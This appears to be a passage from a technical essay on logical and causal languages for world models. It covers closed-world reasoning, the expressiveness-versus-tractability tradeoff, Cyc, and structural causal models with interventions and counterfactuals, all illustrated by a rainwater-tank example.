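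That was an *open-world* reading. Reading the same lines as a *logic program* adds the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything that can't be derived from the rules counts as false. The six-line model needed this convention for dry weather. No rule produces an overflow without rain, and no rule produces an alarm without an overflow, so the alarm stays silent. In effect, the convention turns each "if" into "if and only if".

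The convention also changes the word "not". In a logic program it usually stands for *default negation*, so "not pump" holds whenever nobody can derive that the pump is running, which is weaker than knowing that the pump is off. The two readings agree on very little:

| Facts entered | Plain implications | Closed world |
|---|---|---|
| rain, pump off | alarm | alarm |
| rain | unknown | alarm |
| rain, pump running | unknown | no alarm |
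| no rain | unknown | no alarm |
| nothing | unknown | no alarm |

Under the closed-world assumption, rain alone implies an alarm, but adding the fact that the pump is running removes that conclusion. With plain implications, a new premise can add conclusions but can't remove any. The bottom row is worrying because if the rain gauge breaks and no fact arrives, the closed-world reader concludes that the weather is dry.

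Ordinary databases rely on the same convention. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, describe a university database that lists two computer science courses. If a user asks how many courses the department offers, the database returns two. The entries alone don't justify that answer, because a third course might be missing from the database, or the two course codes might refer to the same course. The answer is justified only if we assume that the list is complete and that different names stand for different things.

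The closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false if it can't be proved, allows more questions to be answered. *Applying the Closed World Assumption to SUMO-based FOL Ontologies* (2018) reports that it raised SUMO's competency on a large commonsense benchmark by more than 50%. A wrong assumption does little harm on a benchmark, but in the yard it could rule out a hose that somebody left on. It seems better to decide separately for each name whether to make the assumption. The switch keeps a full log, so a missing entry means that the pump didn't run, but nobody has a full list of the ways water can get into a tank. Either way, the choice has to be stated in the language.

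Some notations leave it out on purpose. An S-expression is a nested list in brackets, a format best known from the programming language Lisp, and it works well as a design notation for ideas that are still too vague to formalise. Someone can write

```
(overflow (if rain (not pump)))
(alarm (if overflow))
```

before deciding what "if" and "not" mean. A simple program can check that every name has a definition somewhere, and the layout can expose a muddle. In one deliberately broken example, a sketch of intelligence has "world model" and "updateable world model" as separate ingredients. Side by side, they make it plain that being updateable is a property of the world model and not a further ingredient. But it takes a person to notice. The computer has no rule for when an expression is true, so it can't derive the alarm from anything, and `(alarm)` next to `(not alarm)` is just a pair of lists.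 The brackets aren't to blame, since Cyc's language uses them too and comes with a semantics.

### A ladder of logics

Once a language has a semantics, the computational difficulty of inference depends on what the language can express. The logics below are ordered roughly from least to most expressive.

| Language | A sentence it can state and the previous one can't | Cost of deciding what follows |
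|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | "The inlet or the pump is blocked" (a plain list of facts has to specify which) | Decidable, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case |
| Datalog | "Any tank downstream of an overflowing tank is at risk", in one rule for all tanks | Decidable, and fast in the number of facts once the rules are fixed |
| Description logics | "Every tank has an outlet", with no names for the outlets | Usually decidable, with costs from modest to exponential or worse |
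| First-order logic | "Any two pumps that share an inlet also share a fuse" | Undecidable, though a complete search finds every proof that exists |
| Higher-order logic | "A tank is downstream of another only if a finite chain of pipes connects them" | Undecidable, and no sound procedure is complete |

In propositional logic, a program can test a conclusion by adding its negation to the premises and looking for a combination of true and false values that makes them all true. If there is none, the conclusion follows. The four statements in the pump rules have 16 possible combinations, while 300 statements would have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

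Many results in computer science depended on the assumption that the worst cases of this search must take exponential time. In October 2026 that assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, turned out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains OpenAI's algorithm, whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of statements. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. These results won't make checking a world model faster in practice, however. Szeider worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. Engineers use SAT solvers, programs that exploit the regularities of typical problems.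 These often settle very large cases, but with no guarantee about the next one.

Datalog stays cheap because it can't invent new things to talk about. Two rules define "downstream":

```
downstream(X, Y)   if pipe(X, Y)
downstream(X, Z)   if pipe(X, Y) and downstream(Y, Z)
```

With 100 tanks there are at most 10,000 facts of the form "Y is downstream of X", so a program that applies the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears must eventually stop. Stating the chaining rule in propositional logic would take a million lines, one for each triple of tanks. Prolog, a related programming language, also allows terms such as "the outlet of the outlet of tank 3". As Levesque and Brachman point out, this makes it undecidable whether a fact follows from the rules, because there is no limit to the number of new terms.

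A complete prover for first-order logic will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the model, but it may run forever on one that doesn't. An engineer whose prover has run for a week without finding a proof therefore can't tell whether running it longer would produce one.

The table uses "downstream" as its higher-order example, even though Datalog has just defined it in two lines. In first-order logic, those lines establish that connected tanks are downstream of one another, but they don't rule out extra pairs that no pipe connects, and no set of first-order axioms can do that in general. Higher-order logic can, by quantifying over relations and picking out the smallest one that satisfies the rules. Datalog gets the same effect from its closed-world convention, because it never derives the extra pairs. A well-chosen convention can therefore replace a much more computationally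 demanding logic.

A logical model can include numbers as well as yes-or-no facts. Belle notes in *On the relevance of logic for AI* that engineers already use solvers that combine logic with arithmetic over the real numbers. A rule could then refer to a water level of 2.3 metres, though how much arithmetic the rules allow also affects how much computation inference takes.

### What a language leaves unsaid

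Levesque and Brachman argued that there is an unavoidable tradeoff between a language's expressiveness and its tractability, meaning the ability to get answers in reasonable time. In their example, a mathematician with an open problem can leave a prover running for months, but a robot that must determine whether it is raining before it goes out can't depend on a subroutine that might never return.

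They consider two ways round the problem and reject both. Better provers and faster machines help with many questions, but nobody can characterise the typical question, so the robot still has no guarantee of an answer. A time limit guarantees an answer, but then "unknown" depends on the model, the prover's tactics and the machine's speed, so there is no longer a simple account of what the answers mean. The same difficulty arises in English or any other language that can express as much, so formal logic is not the cause.

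The remaining option is to limit what the model may contain. In mathematics, first-order logic mostly serves to describe infinite collections, but in models of the world its main use is handling missing information. "Pump A or pump B has failed" doesn't specify which pump, and "some valve is stuck" doesn't name the valve. Levesque and Brachman conclude that expressive power determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". A map can't show that a river runs through one of two distant towns without showing which. Each thing left open gives a reasoner more cases to consider, and ten independent either-or statements produce 1,024 cases. A database leaves nothing open, so inference in it is little more than looking things up and counting.

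A small addition to a language can make inference much harder. Levesque and Brachman compare two small description languages on the task of deciding whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. The weaker language can describe a person whose friends are all doctors. The stronger one adds an operator for narrowing a relation, so it can also describe a person whose *male* friends are all doctors. In the weaker language, the time needed grows with the square of the length of the descriptions. With the extra operator, the task becomes at least as hard as deciding what follows in propositional logic. The proof shows how to rewrite any propositional problem as a pair of descriptions, so a fast method for comparing descriptions would also solve propositional problems quickly.

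Doyle and Patil (1991) replied in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, partly from hard experience with a restricted language called NIKL. They attack the recommendation that general-purpose systems should leave out whatever makes the worst case slow. Their main evidence is a long list of ordinary concepts that such languages can't define:

- Someone is legally employable in the United States if they are old enough and are either a citizen or a legal immigrant, which needs "or".
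- An unemployed person is a person who is not employed, which needs "not".
- Someone is at risk of infection if they are in contact with a person who is infected or at risk, which needs a definition that refers to itself.

When the language can't express the definition of a word such as "unemployed", the author has to enter the word as an undefined term. The system then can't infer that anyone is unemployed, so an author has to assert it each time, and the term is a bare label of the sort McDermott complained about. Authors who need the full definition write it in program code outside the model. The slow reasoning still happens in that code, in a form that differs from one project to the next.

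Doyle and Patil also found that NIKL accepted some declarations without using them to sort concepts. A user could declare that HAPPY and UNHAPPY exclude each other and together cover every emotional state, but the part of the program that sorted concepts ignored both declarations. It therefore could not distinguish UNHAPPY from EMOTIONAL-STATE, and merged them. This is worse for a reader than a missing feature, because someone reading the text would assume the declarations took effect.

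Doyle and Patil want designers to weigh the value of an answer against the resources needed to get it, rather than judge by worst-case time. Speed had also been harder to guarantee than designers thought. In 1988 Bernhard Nebel proved that complete inference was intractable even for KANDOR, a restricted language that people had conjectured to be fast, and concluded that any non-trivial description language would have the same problem. This was too pessimistic, because inference is tractable in EL, a language that has "some" but not "all", "or" or "not". Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, note that SNOMED CT uses a variant of EL. Hundreds of thousands of medical definitions can be written in it.

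Doyle and Patil are right that a general world model needs "or" and "not", and that an average user can live with an occasional timeout. But for a safety question, the answer "the model doesn't imply a flood" is useful only if the inference procedure is complete, meaning it would have found any flood the model did imply. There is therefore a good case for keeping the part of a model that bears on such questions in a language where inference is guaranteed to finish. Levesque and Brachman, who never claimed that one language was best, pointed with approval to KRYPTON, which combined a full first-order prover with a fast, specialised reasoner for definitions.

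### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who began the Cyc project in 1984, took that combination much further. He wanted a computer to have the common sense that people take for granted, such as knowing that a horse has one head and keeps it for life. Lenat and Marcus (2023) report in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc took 2,000 person-years of work and contains tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Without good general rules, it would have needed far more. Recording separately that no moose is a mouse, and doing the same for every pair among 10,000 common kinds of living thing, would have taken around a hundred million statements. The team instead gave Cyc the biological taxonomy and one rule that two groups share no members unless one contains the other.

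Cyc started with a simple language, but the team soon found it too weak to express some of what people tell each other, such as what one government hopes another believes. By the late 1980s they had moved to CycL, a higher-order logic that also allows statements about other statements. Lenat and Marcus don't think a fast general method of reasoning in such a language exists, so Cyc separates what the system knows from how it reasons. People read and write assertions in CycL, while more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, up from 20 in 1989, work on their own copies of the knowledge in whatever format suits them. One works out in advance everything that follows from relations such as "is located in", so checking whether Austin is in the Milky Way takes one lookup instead of dozens of steps. Another balances chemical equations. When Cyc is too slow at a new task, the team shows its reasoning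 to human experts, asks how they avoid so many steps, and often turns the answer into a new reasoner.

Cyc used to call a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat admits in a footnote that over a million queries in a row had reached it and every one had timed out. The team turned it off about ten years before the paper appeared, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

Cyc gave up completeness with little practical loss, a sensible tradeoff for its usual work. But someone checking a model can't predict what Cyc will conclude even with perfect knowledge of CycL, because Cyc will never derive a consequence that no special reasoner covers. Someone also has to make sure that the reasoners' copies still match the CycL text.

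The readable layer does help a checker. Cyc records each step of an argument, along with the source of every fact and rule in it, and can translate the result into stilted but passable English. When an author enters an assertion that seems to contradict an old one, a tool flags the conflict. Often each assertion is true in a different setting, so the author puts them in separate contexts. Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts, which let it store without contradiction that Jedi exist in *Star Wars* but not in the real world.

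Nearly all of Cyc's assertions are true only by default, so it collects arguments for and against an answer and prefers the more specific ones. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc concludes that Fred from Vitoria probably speaks Basque. This approach handles exceptions well but is less reliable for long arguments, and Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held in 99% of cases, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold in only 37%, so a reader could approve every step and still be wrong to believe the conclusion.

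Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) reports that Cyc accumulated about 30 million assertions at a cost of about $200 million, and judges the project a failure. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading and run its own scientific experiments, but it never did. Liu sees no evidence that it ever had general intelligence. This is a fair judgment of Lenat's ambition, but a readable model of a water system doesn't need to learn science on its own. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) raises a more relevant objection, that Cyc is proprietary and complex. The main evidence that the two layers work well together is Lenat's own account, which outsiders have had little chance to check.

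## Interventions and counterfactuals in structural causal models

The logics from Datalog to higher-order logic have no built-in way to distinguish seeing that the pump is running from switching it on. "The pump is running" is true in both cases, so the same conclusions follow. Ignoring the difference can reverse the answer to whether an operator should switch the pump on.

### Seeing the pump run and making it run

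Suppose the site's log covers 1,000 days, and the frequencies happen to match the model's probabilities exactly.

| Weather and pump | Days | Overflows |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, pump running | 270 | 54 |
| Rain, pump idle | 30 | 24 |
| Dry, pump running | 70 | 0 |
| Dry, pump idle | 630 | 0 |

The pump ran on 340 days, and the tank overflowed on 54 of them, a frequency of 0.159. The pump was idle on 660 days, and the tank overflowed on 24 of them, a frequency of 0.036. Going by these totals, an overflow is more than four times as likely when the pump is running.

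Now suppose the operator fixes the switch at "on" for another 1,000 days. This doesn't affect the weather, so it still rains on 300 days. The tank overflows on a fifth of those, or 60 days, a rate of 0.06. With the switch fixed at "off", it overflows on four fifths of the rainy days, or 240 days, a rate of 0.24. Pumping therefore prevents three quarters of the overflows.

Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(pump on) for setting a variable from outside. The four calculations differ in the probability of rain that goes into them:

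```
P(overflow | pump on)        =  P(rain | pump on)  × 0.2  =  (0.27 / 0.34) × 0.2  =  0.159
P(overflow | pump off)       =  P(rain | pump off) × 0.8  =  (0.03 / 0.66) × 0.8  =  0.036
P(overflow | do(pump on))    =  P(rain) × 0.2             =  0.3 × 0.2            =  0.06
P(overflow | do(pump off))   =  P(rain) × 0.8             =  0.3 × 0.8            =  0.24
```

Seeing the pump running raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.79, while seeing it idle lowers the probability to 0.05. Switching the pump on or off by hand leaves the probability at 0.3.

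The reversal can also make a harmful action look helpful. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical population in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. If officials gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everybody else. Physicians prescribe it mainly for high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant people have. Overall survival under the physicians' choices is 44%, higher than under either uniform policy, so the officials should let physicians keep deciding who gets the drug.

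### What a structural causal model contains

To calculate such effects in general, we need a model that specifies how each variable gets its value. Bareinboim and colleagues define a *structural causal model* as four things, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

- U is a set of background variables, whose values come from outside the model.
- V is a set of variables that the model explains.
- F contains one function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes in V and some of the background variables.
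- P(U) is a probability distribution over the background variables.

All the randomness is in P(U). Once the background variables have values, the functions fix everything else, provided that no variable depends on itself through a loop. Here is the pump model in this form, where the background variables R, C and S are independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

```
rain      ←  R < 0.3
pump      ←  C < 0.9  if rain;   C < 0.1  if not rain
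overflow  ←  rain and (S < 0.2  if pump;   S < 0.8  if not pump)
alarm     ←  overflow
```

The arrow means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, but not the other way round. To model an intervention, we replace the equation of the variable we are setting and keep the rest, including P(U). For example, do(pump on) replaces the second line with "pump ← on". In the diagram, this deletes the arrow from rain to pump. The standard name for the result, used in Geffner's *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan* (2021), is a "mutilated" network. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, Pearl credits a 1991 lecture by the philosopher Peter Spirtes with showing him how an intervention changes a diagram. The economist Trygve Haavelmo was already modifying equations to represent interventions in 1943.

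Replacing an equation affects only what is downstream of it. If we see that the alarm is silent, we can conclude that the tank hasn't overflowed. But if we cut the alarm's wire, we replace the last line with "alarm ← off", and overflows remain as likely as before.

Four equations thus predict the effects of 81 combinations of actions, including doing nothing, because we can leave each of the four variables alone, switch it on or switch it off. Geffner compares such models with planning languages, in which an author writes down the preconditions and effects of each kind of action. Both describe the effects of actions compactly, but a structural causal model needs no separate entry for each action.

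The price is an assumption called the *independence of mechanisms*, or modularity. Changing how one variable gets its value must leave the other equations as they were. Formally, once we know a variable's direct causes, it makes no difference whether someone has intervened elsewhere:

```
P(variable | its direct causes, do(anything else))  =  P(variable | its direct causes)
```

For the pump, this means that the tank overflows in rain with probability 0.2 whether the controller or a person started the pump. That could easily be false. The manual switch might bypass the controller's speed regulation, so that a pump switched on by hand moves less water, or the operator might come to rely on the pump and stop clearing the drain. A reader couldn't discover this from the four equations or from a log of a period when only the controller ran the pump, so a checker has to ask how the equipment works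 or try it.

### A language for what would happen

The equations describe the mechanism, but people also need a way to state claims about it and derive one claim from another. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern gave such a language in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000). Its basic formula is

```
[Y ← y] φ
```

which means that φ would hold if Y were set to y. Here φ is an ordinary statement built from claims such as "overflow = yes" with "and", "or" and "not". The brackets can set several variables at once, and the formulas can themselves be joined with "and", "or" and "not". But φ can't contain another intervention.

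To find out whether a formula is true, we fix the background variables, replace the equation for Y, solve the new set of equations and check φ. Suppose that one night R is 0.1, C is 0.95 and S is 0.5. Then it rains, the pump stays off and the tank overflows. On that night these formulas are true:

```
[pump ← on]    not overflow        (0.5 is below 0.8 but not below 0.2)
[alarm ← off]  overflow            (silencing the alarm doesn't help)
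[rain ← no]    not alarm
```

Halpern gives rules for deriving formulas from one another without using the equations. One of them, *effectiveness*, is that if we set Y to y, then Y is y. Another, *composition*, is that if setting Y to y would make W equal w, then setting W to w as well changes nothing. Together with a few others, these rules are sound and complete for models without feedback. Halpern also covers models with feedback, whose equations may have several solutions or none.

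Setting several variables at once helps identify what caused an event. In a standard puzzle, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw doesn't count as a cause under a simple test of whether the bottle would have broken anyway. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause lets us hold other variables at their actual values. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so we can hold that fixed while stopping Suzy from throwing. The bottle then stays whole, so Suzy's throw was a cause. *Extending Causal Models from Machines into Humans* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2019) applies the definition to a car that runs into the one ahead while merging onto a freeway. The paper combines a fault tree for the vehicle with a model of the driver, because the crash in its scenario requires both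 a faulty collision-avoidance system and a human mistake.

The basic language is less suited to causes that are only possibilities. *Causal Kripke Models* (Ding, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who packs an umbrella for London because it may rain there. The cause is the possibility of rain, since it may stay dry. The paper adds operators for possibility and knowledge, and gives each variable its own equation in each of several possible worlds.

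### Observing, intervening and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about a causal model into three levels. Bareinboim and colleagues define a formal language for each level, and these languages differ only in the probabilities they allow.

| Level | A question about the pump | What a formula may refer to |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | The pump is running. How likely is an overflow? | Probabilities of events |
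| Intervening | How likely is an overflow if I switch the pump on? | Also probabilities of events under an intervention |
| Imagining | The pump was off and the tank overflowed. Would it have overflowed with the pump on? | Also joint probabilities of events under different interventions |

A structural causal model answers questions at all three levels, but Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard prove that data from one level almost never settle the level above. A higher level *collapses* to a lower one, relative to a given model, if every other model that agrees with it on all lower-level statements also agrees on all higher-level ones. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* is that the models in which any collapse occurs have measure zero, so a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models has zero probability of containing a collapse.

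The lower step, from observing to intervening, is the easier one to see. Three very different models fit the pump log perfectly:

| How the model explains the log | P(overflow) under do(pump on) | P(overflow) under do(pump off) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain makes the controller start the pump | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| The pump starts by chance and brings on the rain | 0.159 | 0.036 |
| A hidden factor sets all four variables, which don't affect one another | 0.078 | 0.078 |

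The second model is absurd, but the original's notation can express it, with "pump with probability 0.34" in the first line and rain depending on the pump. It matches every frequency in the log, so more days of logging wouldn't rule it out. This step never works from observations alone because, as in the third model, a hidden factor can produce any set of correlations.

People get past this by adding causal knowledge or by experimenting. An engineer knows, for example, that running a pump doesn't cause rain. Anyone with the right diagram and a log that includes the weather can calculate the 0.06 without touching the switch. An operator who doubts the diagram can toss a coin each morning to decide whether to run the pump, so that the weather no longer influences the decision. The theorem is compatible with both methods. Like the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes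 out", it only rules out getting the answer from observations without such help.

A checker doesn't always need to know which model is true, because rival models may agree on the question that matters. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that fit the same observed data and measures how far one has to go beyond that data to resolve their disagreements about interventions.

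### Would the tank have overflowed with the pump on?

One night it rained, the pump was off and the tank overflowed. The manager wants to know whether the pump would have prevented it. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) describes the standard calculation in three steps, which for the equations above go like this:

1. *Abduction*: work out what the facts reveal about the background variables. The tank overflowed with the pump off, so S was below 0.8, and it could have been anywhere in that range.
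2. *Action*: replace the pump's equation with "pump ← on".
3. *Prediction*: solve the new equations, keeping what the first step revealed. With the pump on, the tank overflows if S is below 0.2, and the chance of this is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

In these equations, a low S could stand for a violent storm, and the same storm threatens the tank whether the pump is on or off. But another model replaces S with two independent random numbers:

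```
overflow  ←  rain and (S₁ < 0.2  if pump;   S₂ < 0.8  if not pump)
```

Here the tank overflows for unrelated reasons in the two cases. A clogged filter might cause the overflow when the pump is on, and a blocked drain might cause it when the pump is off. The overflow shows that S₂ was below 0.8 but gives no evidence about S₁, so the tank would have overflowed with probability 0.20.

The two models have the same diagram and the same probabilities in every line. They also predict the same results for every intervention on any combination of the four variables. Their differences appear when we sort rainy nights by what would happen with the pump on and with it off. The last column shows a third model, in which the pump prevents a flood in exactly the storms that would otherwise flood the tank, and causes one in all the others.

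| On a rainy night, the tank would overflow | One shared cause | Two separate causes | Opposite causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| either way | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| only with the pump off | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| only with the pump on | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| neither way | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Answer to the manager | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

In each column, the first and second rows add up to 0.8, and the first and third to 0.2. An experiment can measure these two totals, but not how they overlap. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), interventions concern the separate distribution of each outcome, and counterfactuals concern their joint distribution or what happens to one individual. To observe the overlap directly, someone would have to run the same night twice. Pearl makes this point about drug trials in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks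 from the Causal Revolution* (2018), where he notes that nobody can see how treated patients would have done without the drug.

For the pump, the answer has to lie between 0 and 0.25, but Bareinboim and colleagues give an example where experiments don't narrow the answer at all. A coin toss decides which half of the patients get a treatment, and half of each group recover. In one model, a second coin decides who recovers and the treatment does nothing. In another, the second coin decides what kind of patient someone is, and the treatment saves one kind and kills the other. No experiment on treatment and recovery can tell the two models apart. Suppose a patient took the treatment and died. The probability that the patient would have lived without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

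Some questions at this level are easier. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) counts among counterfactuals the distribution of an outcome under one treatment for those who got a different one. For example, on the days when the pump was idle, it rained about 4.5% of the time and the tank overflowed 3.6% of the time. If the pump had been on, the tank would have overflowed on 0.045 × 0.2, or about 0.9%, of those days. All three columns of the table give this number. The manager's question is harder because it also conditions on the overflow.

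### What the notation has to state

The six-line text is therefore enough to answer questions about observing and intervening, but not the manager's question. It gives the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 but doesn't specify whether both depend on the same random event. A language for counterfactuals has to specify this, whether by writing out the equations with their noise terms or in some other way. The line of Python that generated the same probabilities compared a single random number with both thresholds, so reading it as a causal model would give 0.25. But its author used one random number only to save characters, so it would be rash to settle an insurance claim on that basis.

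An author who doesn't know the noise structure can often state a weaker assumption. For example, an engineer might be sure that running the pump never floods a tank that would otherwise have been safe. This assumption puts a zero in the third row of the table and makes the answer exactly 0.25. Without it, the language could return the range from 0 to 0.25, which is probably the most honest answer for most models. It shouldn't silently choose a noise structure and report one number.

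*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021), a follow-up to the hierarchy theorem, proves that no statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to let people infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments in general. This holds even if they know the order in which the variables get their values. Support for such an assumption has to come from somewhere else, such as an understanding of how pumps work.

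The theorem's "almost never" applies to models drawn at random, so it may not hold for engineered systems such as alarm circuits. Engineers work hard to make components deterministic, and determinism is one of the exceptions to the theorem. In the pump model, the alarm sounds exactly when the tank overflows. If it sounded last night, it would have stayed silent without the overflow, and every model that gives the same answers about interventions gives that answer too. Language models may be another exception. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) finds that their unusual structure gives all three levels the same distributions, at least for questions that condition only on the model's root variable. The parts of a model that describe well-made equipment may therefore need no extra notation, while those that describe weather, people and wear usually do.

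Whether a model needs the third level, counterfactuals, depends on what it is for. Deciding whether to run the pump tonight requires only the second level, interventions. Accident investigations require the third because they involve questions of blame, harm and explanation. The author of a safety specification may also rely on counterfactuals without realizing it, by forbidding a system to *cause* an overflow rather than just to let the chance of one exceed 5%.

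### When setting a variable can mean several things

All these calculations take for granted that "set the pump to on" names one definite action. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), show how this can fail when a variable summarises others. Total cholesterol is made up mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In their invented example, each is either low or high:

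| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

The effect of setting total cholesterol to medium depends on how we do it. The risk is 0.1 if we raise HDL and 0.8 if we raise LDL, so the expression do(total = medium) is grammatical but has no single answer. Observing medium cholesterol is less ambiguous. In the example's population, 44% of people have it, and their risk is 0.61, a mixture of the two cases.

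Spirtes and Scheines consider what a program should return. It could give both values, average them using a guess about which method people will use, or reply "can't tell". Returning one value as if it were the only one would be misleading, but a randomised trial does this. A trial of a diet that happens to raise HDL finds that medium cholesterol is safe, and its data don't show that another diet could have the opposite effect. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), something like this happened in practice. Researchers assigned patients to diets that changed total cholesterol, and some experiments found that higher levels reduced heart disease while others found that they increased it.

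The problem is the choice of variables, so a better diagram of the same two wouldn't have helped. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) works through a version of the case in which total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, but neither an arrow from cholesterol to disease nor one from disease to cholesterol predicts the interventions correctly. But a coarse variable can be harmless, because whether an intervention is ambiguous depends on which effect the reader is asking about. Spirtes and Scheines change their numbers so that the risk of heart disease is 0.3 for both kinds of medium cholesterol, and then do(total = medium) has a definite effect on heart disease. Its effect on another illness in the example is still ambiguous, because that illness depends on HDL alone.

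Standard causal models can't solve this by including LDL, HDL and their total together, because they permit interventions on any set of variables. An intervention could set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, which is arithmetically impossible. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends these models with constraints such as total = LDL + HDL, which every solution must satisfy under any intervention.

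Their simplest example shows how easily such a model can mislead a reader. Outside conditions fix the temperature at 35 °C, a constraint links Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a patient suffers heatstroke at 40 °C or more. Now set the Fahrenheit variable to 104, which is 40 °C. The Celsius equation is still in force and still gives 35, so the equations and the constraint have no solution. In Halpern's language, a formula is true if φ holds in every solution. When there are none, this is trivially so, and

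```
[Fahrenheit ← 104] no heatstroke
```

comes out true. So does the formula that predicts heatstroke. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an operation, disc, that disconnects a variable from its equation. With [disc(Celsius), Fahrenheit ← 104], the constraint sets the Celsius variable to 40 and the patient gets heatstroke. An author can now spell out which part of the system an intervention overrides. The language could also protect readers by reporting that an intervention has no solution before it evaluates anything about the result.

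The pump model has a milder version of the problem. "Pump on" may mean full speed or half speed, and the operator may start it before the storm or once the tank is nearly full. The number 0.06 is right only if the operator runs the pump roughly as the controller does.

### Equations with more than one answer

Equations can also have several solutions. This happens when variables affect each other in a loop, but *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) allows it even without loops, by letting an equation return a set of possible values instead of a single one. The change responds to the objection that standard models treat counterfactual outcomes as predetermined. Suppose a patient dies of a fatal condition without receiving a treatment that sometimes works. In a standard model, the background variables had definite values in her case, so with treatment she would either certainly have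 recovered or certainly have died. Philosophers have objected to this since David Lewis in 1973, and the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn argue that such predetermined outcomes make sense only if the whole future is already fixed.

Beckers drops the hidden values. The equation for recovery gives {no} without treatment and {yes, no} with it. Alongside [Y ← y]φ, which now means that φ holds in every solution, the language uses ⟨Y ← y⟩φ, meaning that φ holds in at least one. Both of these are then true of the patient:

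```
⟨treatment ← yes⟩ recovery          she might have recovered
⟨treatment ← yes⟩ not recovery      she might not have
```

and neither outcome is certain. One more rule keeps counterfactuals tied to the facts. Whatever an equation actually returned for the actual values of a variable's causes, it returns again for those same values in the imagined case. If a treated patient did recover, then "if she were treated, she would recover" is true of her, with no second toss of the coin. Beckers criticises a similar logic by Fausto Barbero because it lacks this property.

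When it uses probabilities instead of sets, the approach can calculate counterfactuals directly from a diagram with numbers, assuming that no relevant variable is missing. Beckers calls this assumption very strong and says it needs careful justification. In the manager's question the pump is on, and there is no record from the actual night of what the overflow equation returns for "rain, pump on". The rule therefore uses the probability in the text, so the answer is 0.2.

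This looks doubtful for a rainwater tank. An overflow with the pump off is some evidence of a heavy storm, and a heavy storm is also more dangerous with the pump on. But if the modeller adds the storm's severity as a variable, and the overflow depends on it as it depended on S, Beckers's rule also gives 0.25. The two approaches therefore differ on the original text because they make different assumptions about causes that the author left out. Recording how hard it rains would be a better way for a site to answer its manager's question.

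## Interventions in rules, programs and continuous systems

Structural causal models usually have a fixed, finite list of variables and no loops. The site's engineers might want to model any number of tanks, a controller that reacts to the water level it is changing, or a level that rises and falls continuously. For these they would more naturally write rules, a simulation program or differential equations. Each kind of language needs its own definition of setting a variable from outside, and these definitions sometimes conflict.

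### Rules as causes

Suppose an operator cuts the alarm's wire, and we record this by adding "not alarm" to the pump rules. If "alarm if overflow" is a plain implication, the rules now imply that the tank hasn't overflowed, as if cutting the wire had prevented a flood. This happens because an implication has no causal direction, so "alarm if overflow" is equivalent to "no overflow if no alarm".

Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, restore the direction by reading the rule as "overflow causes alarm". In their example, smoking causes people to carry matches, but slipping matches into someone's pocket doesn't make them smoke. To model an intervention on a variable, they delete every rule that has the variable as its conclusion, and add the variable as a fact if the intervention makes it true. Cutting the wire therefore deletes the alarm rule, and the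 alarm is off by default negation. The overflow rule stays, so floods are as likely as before.

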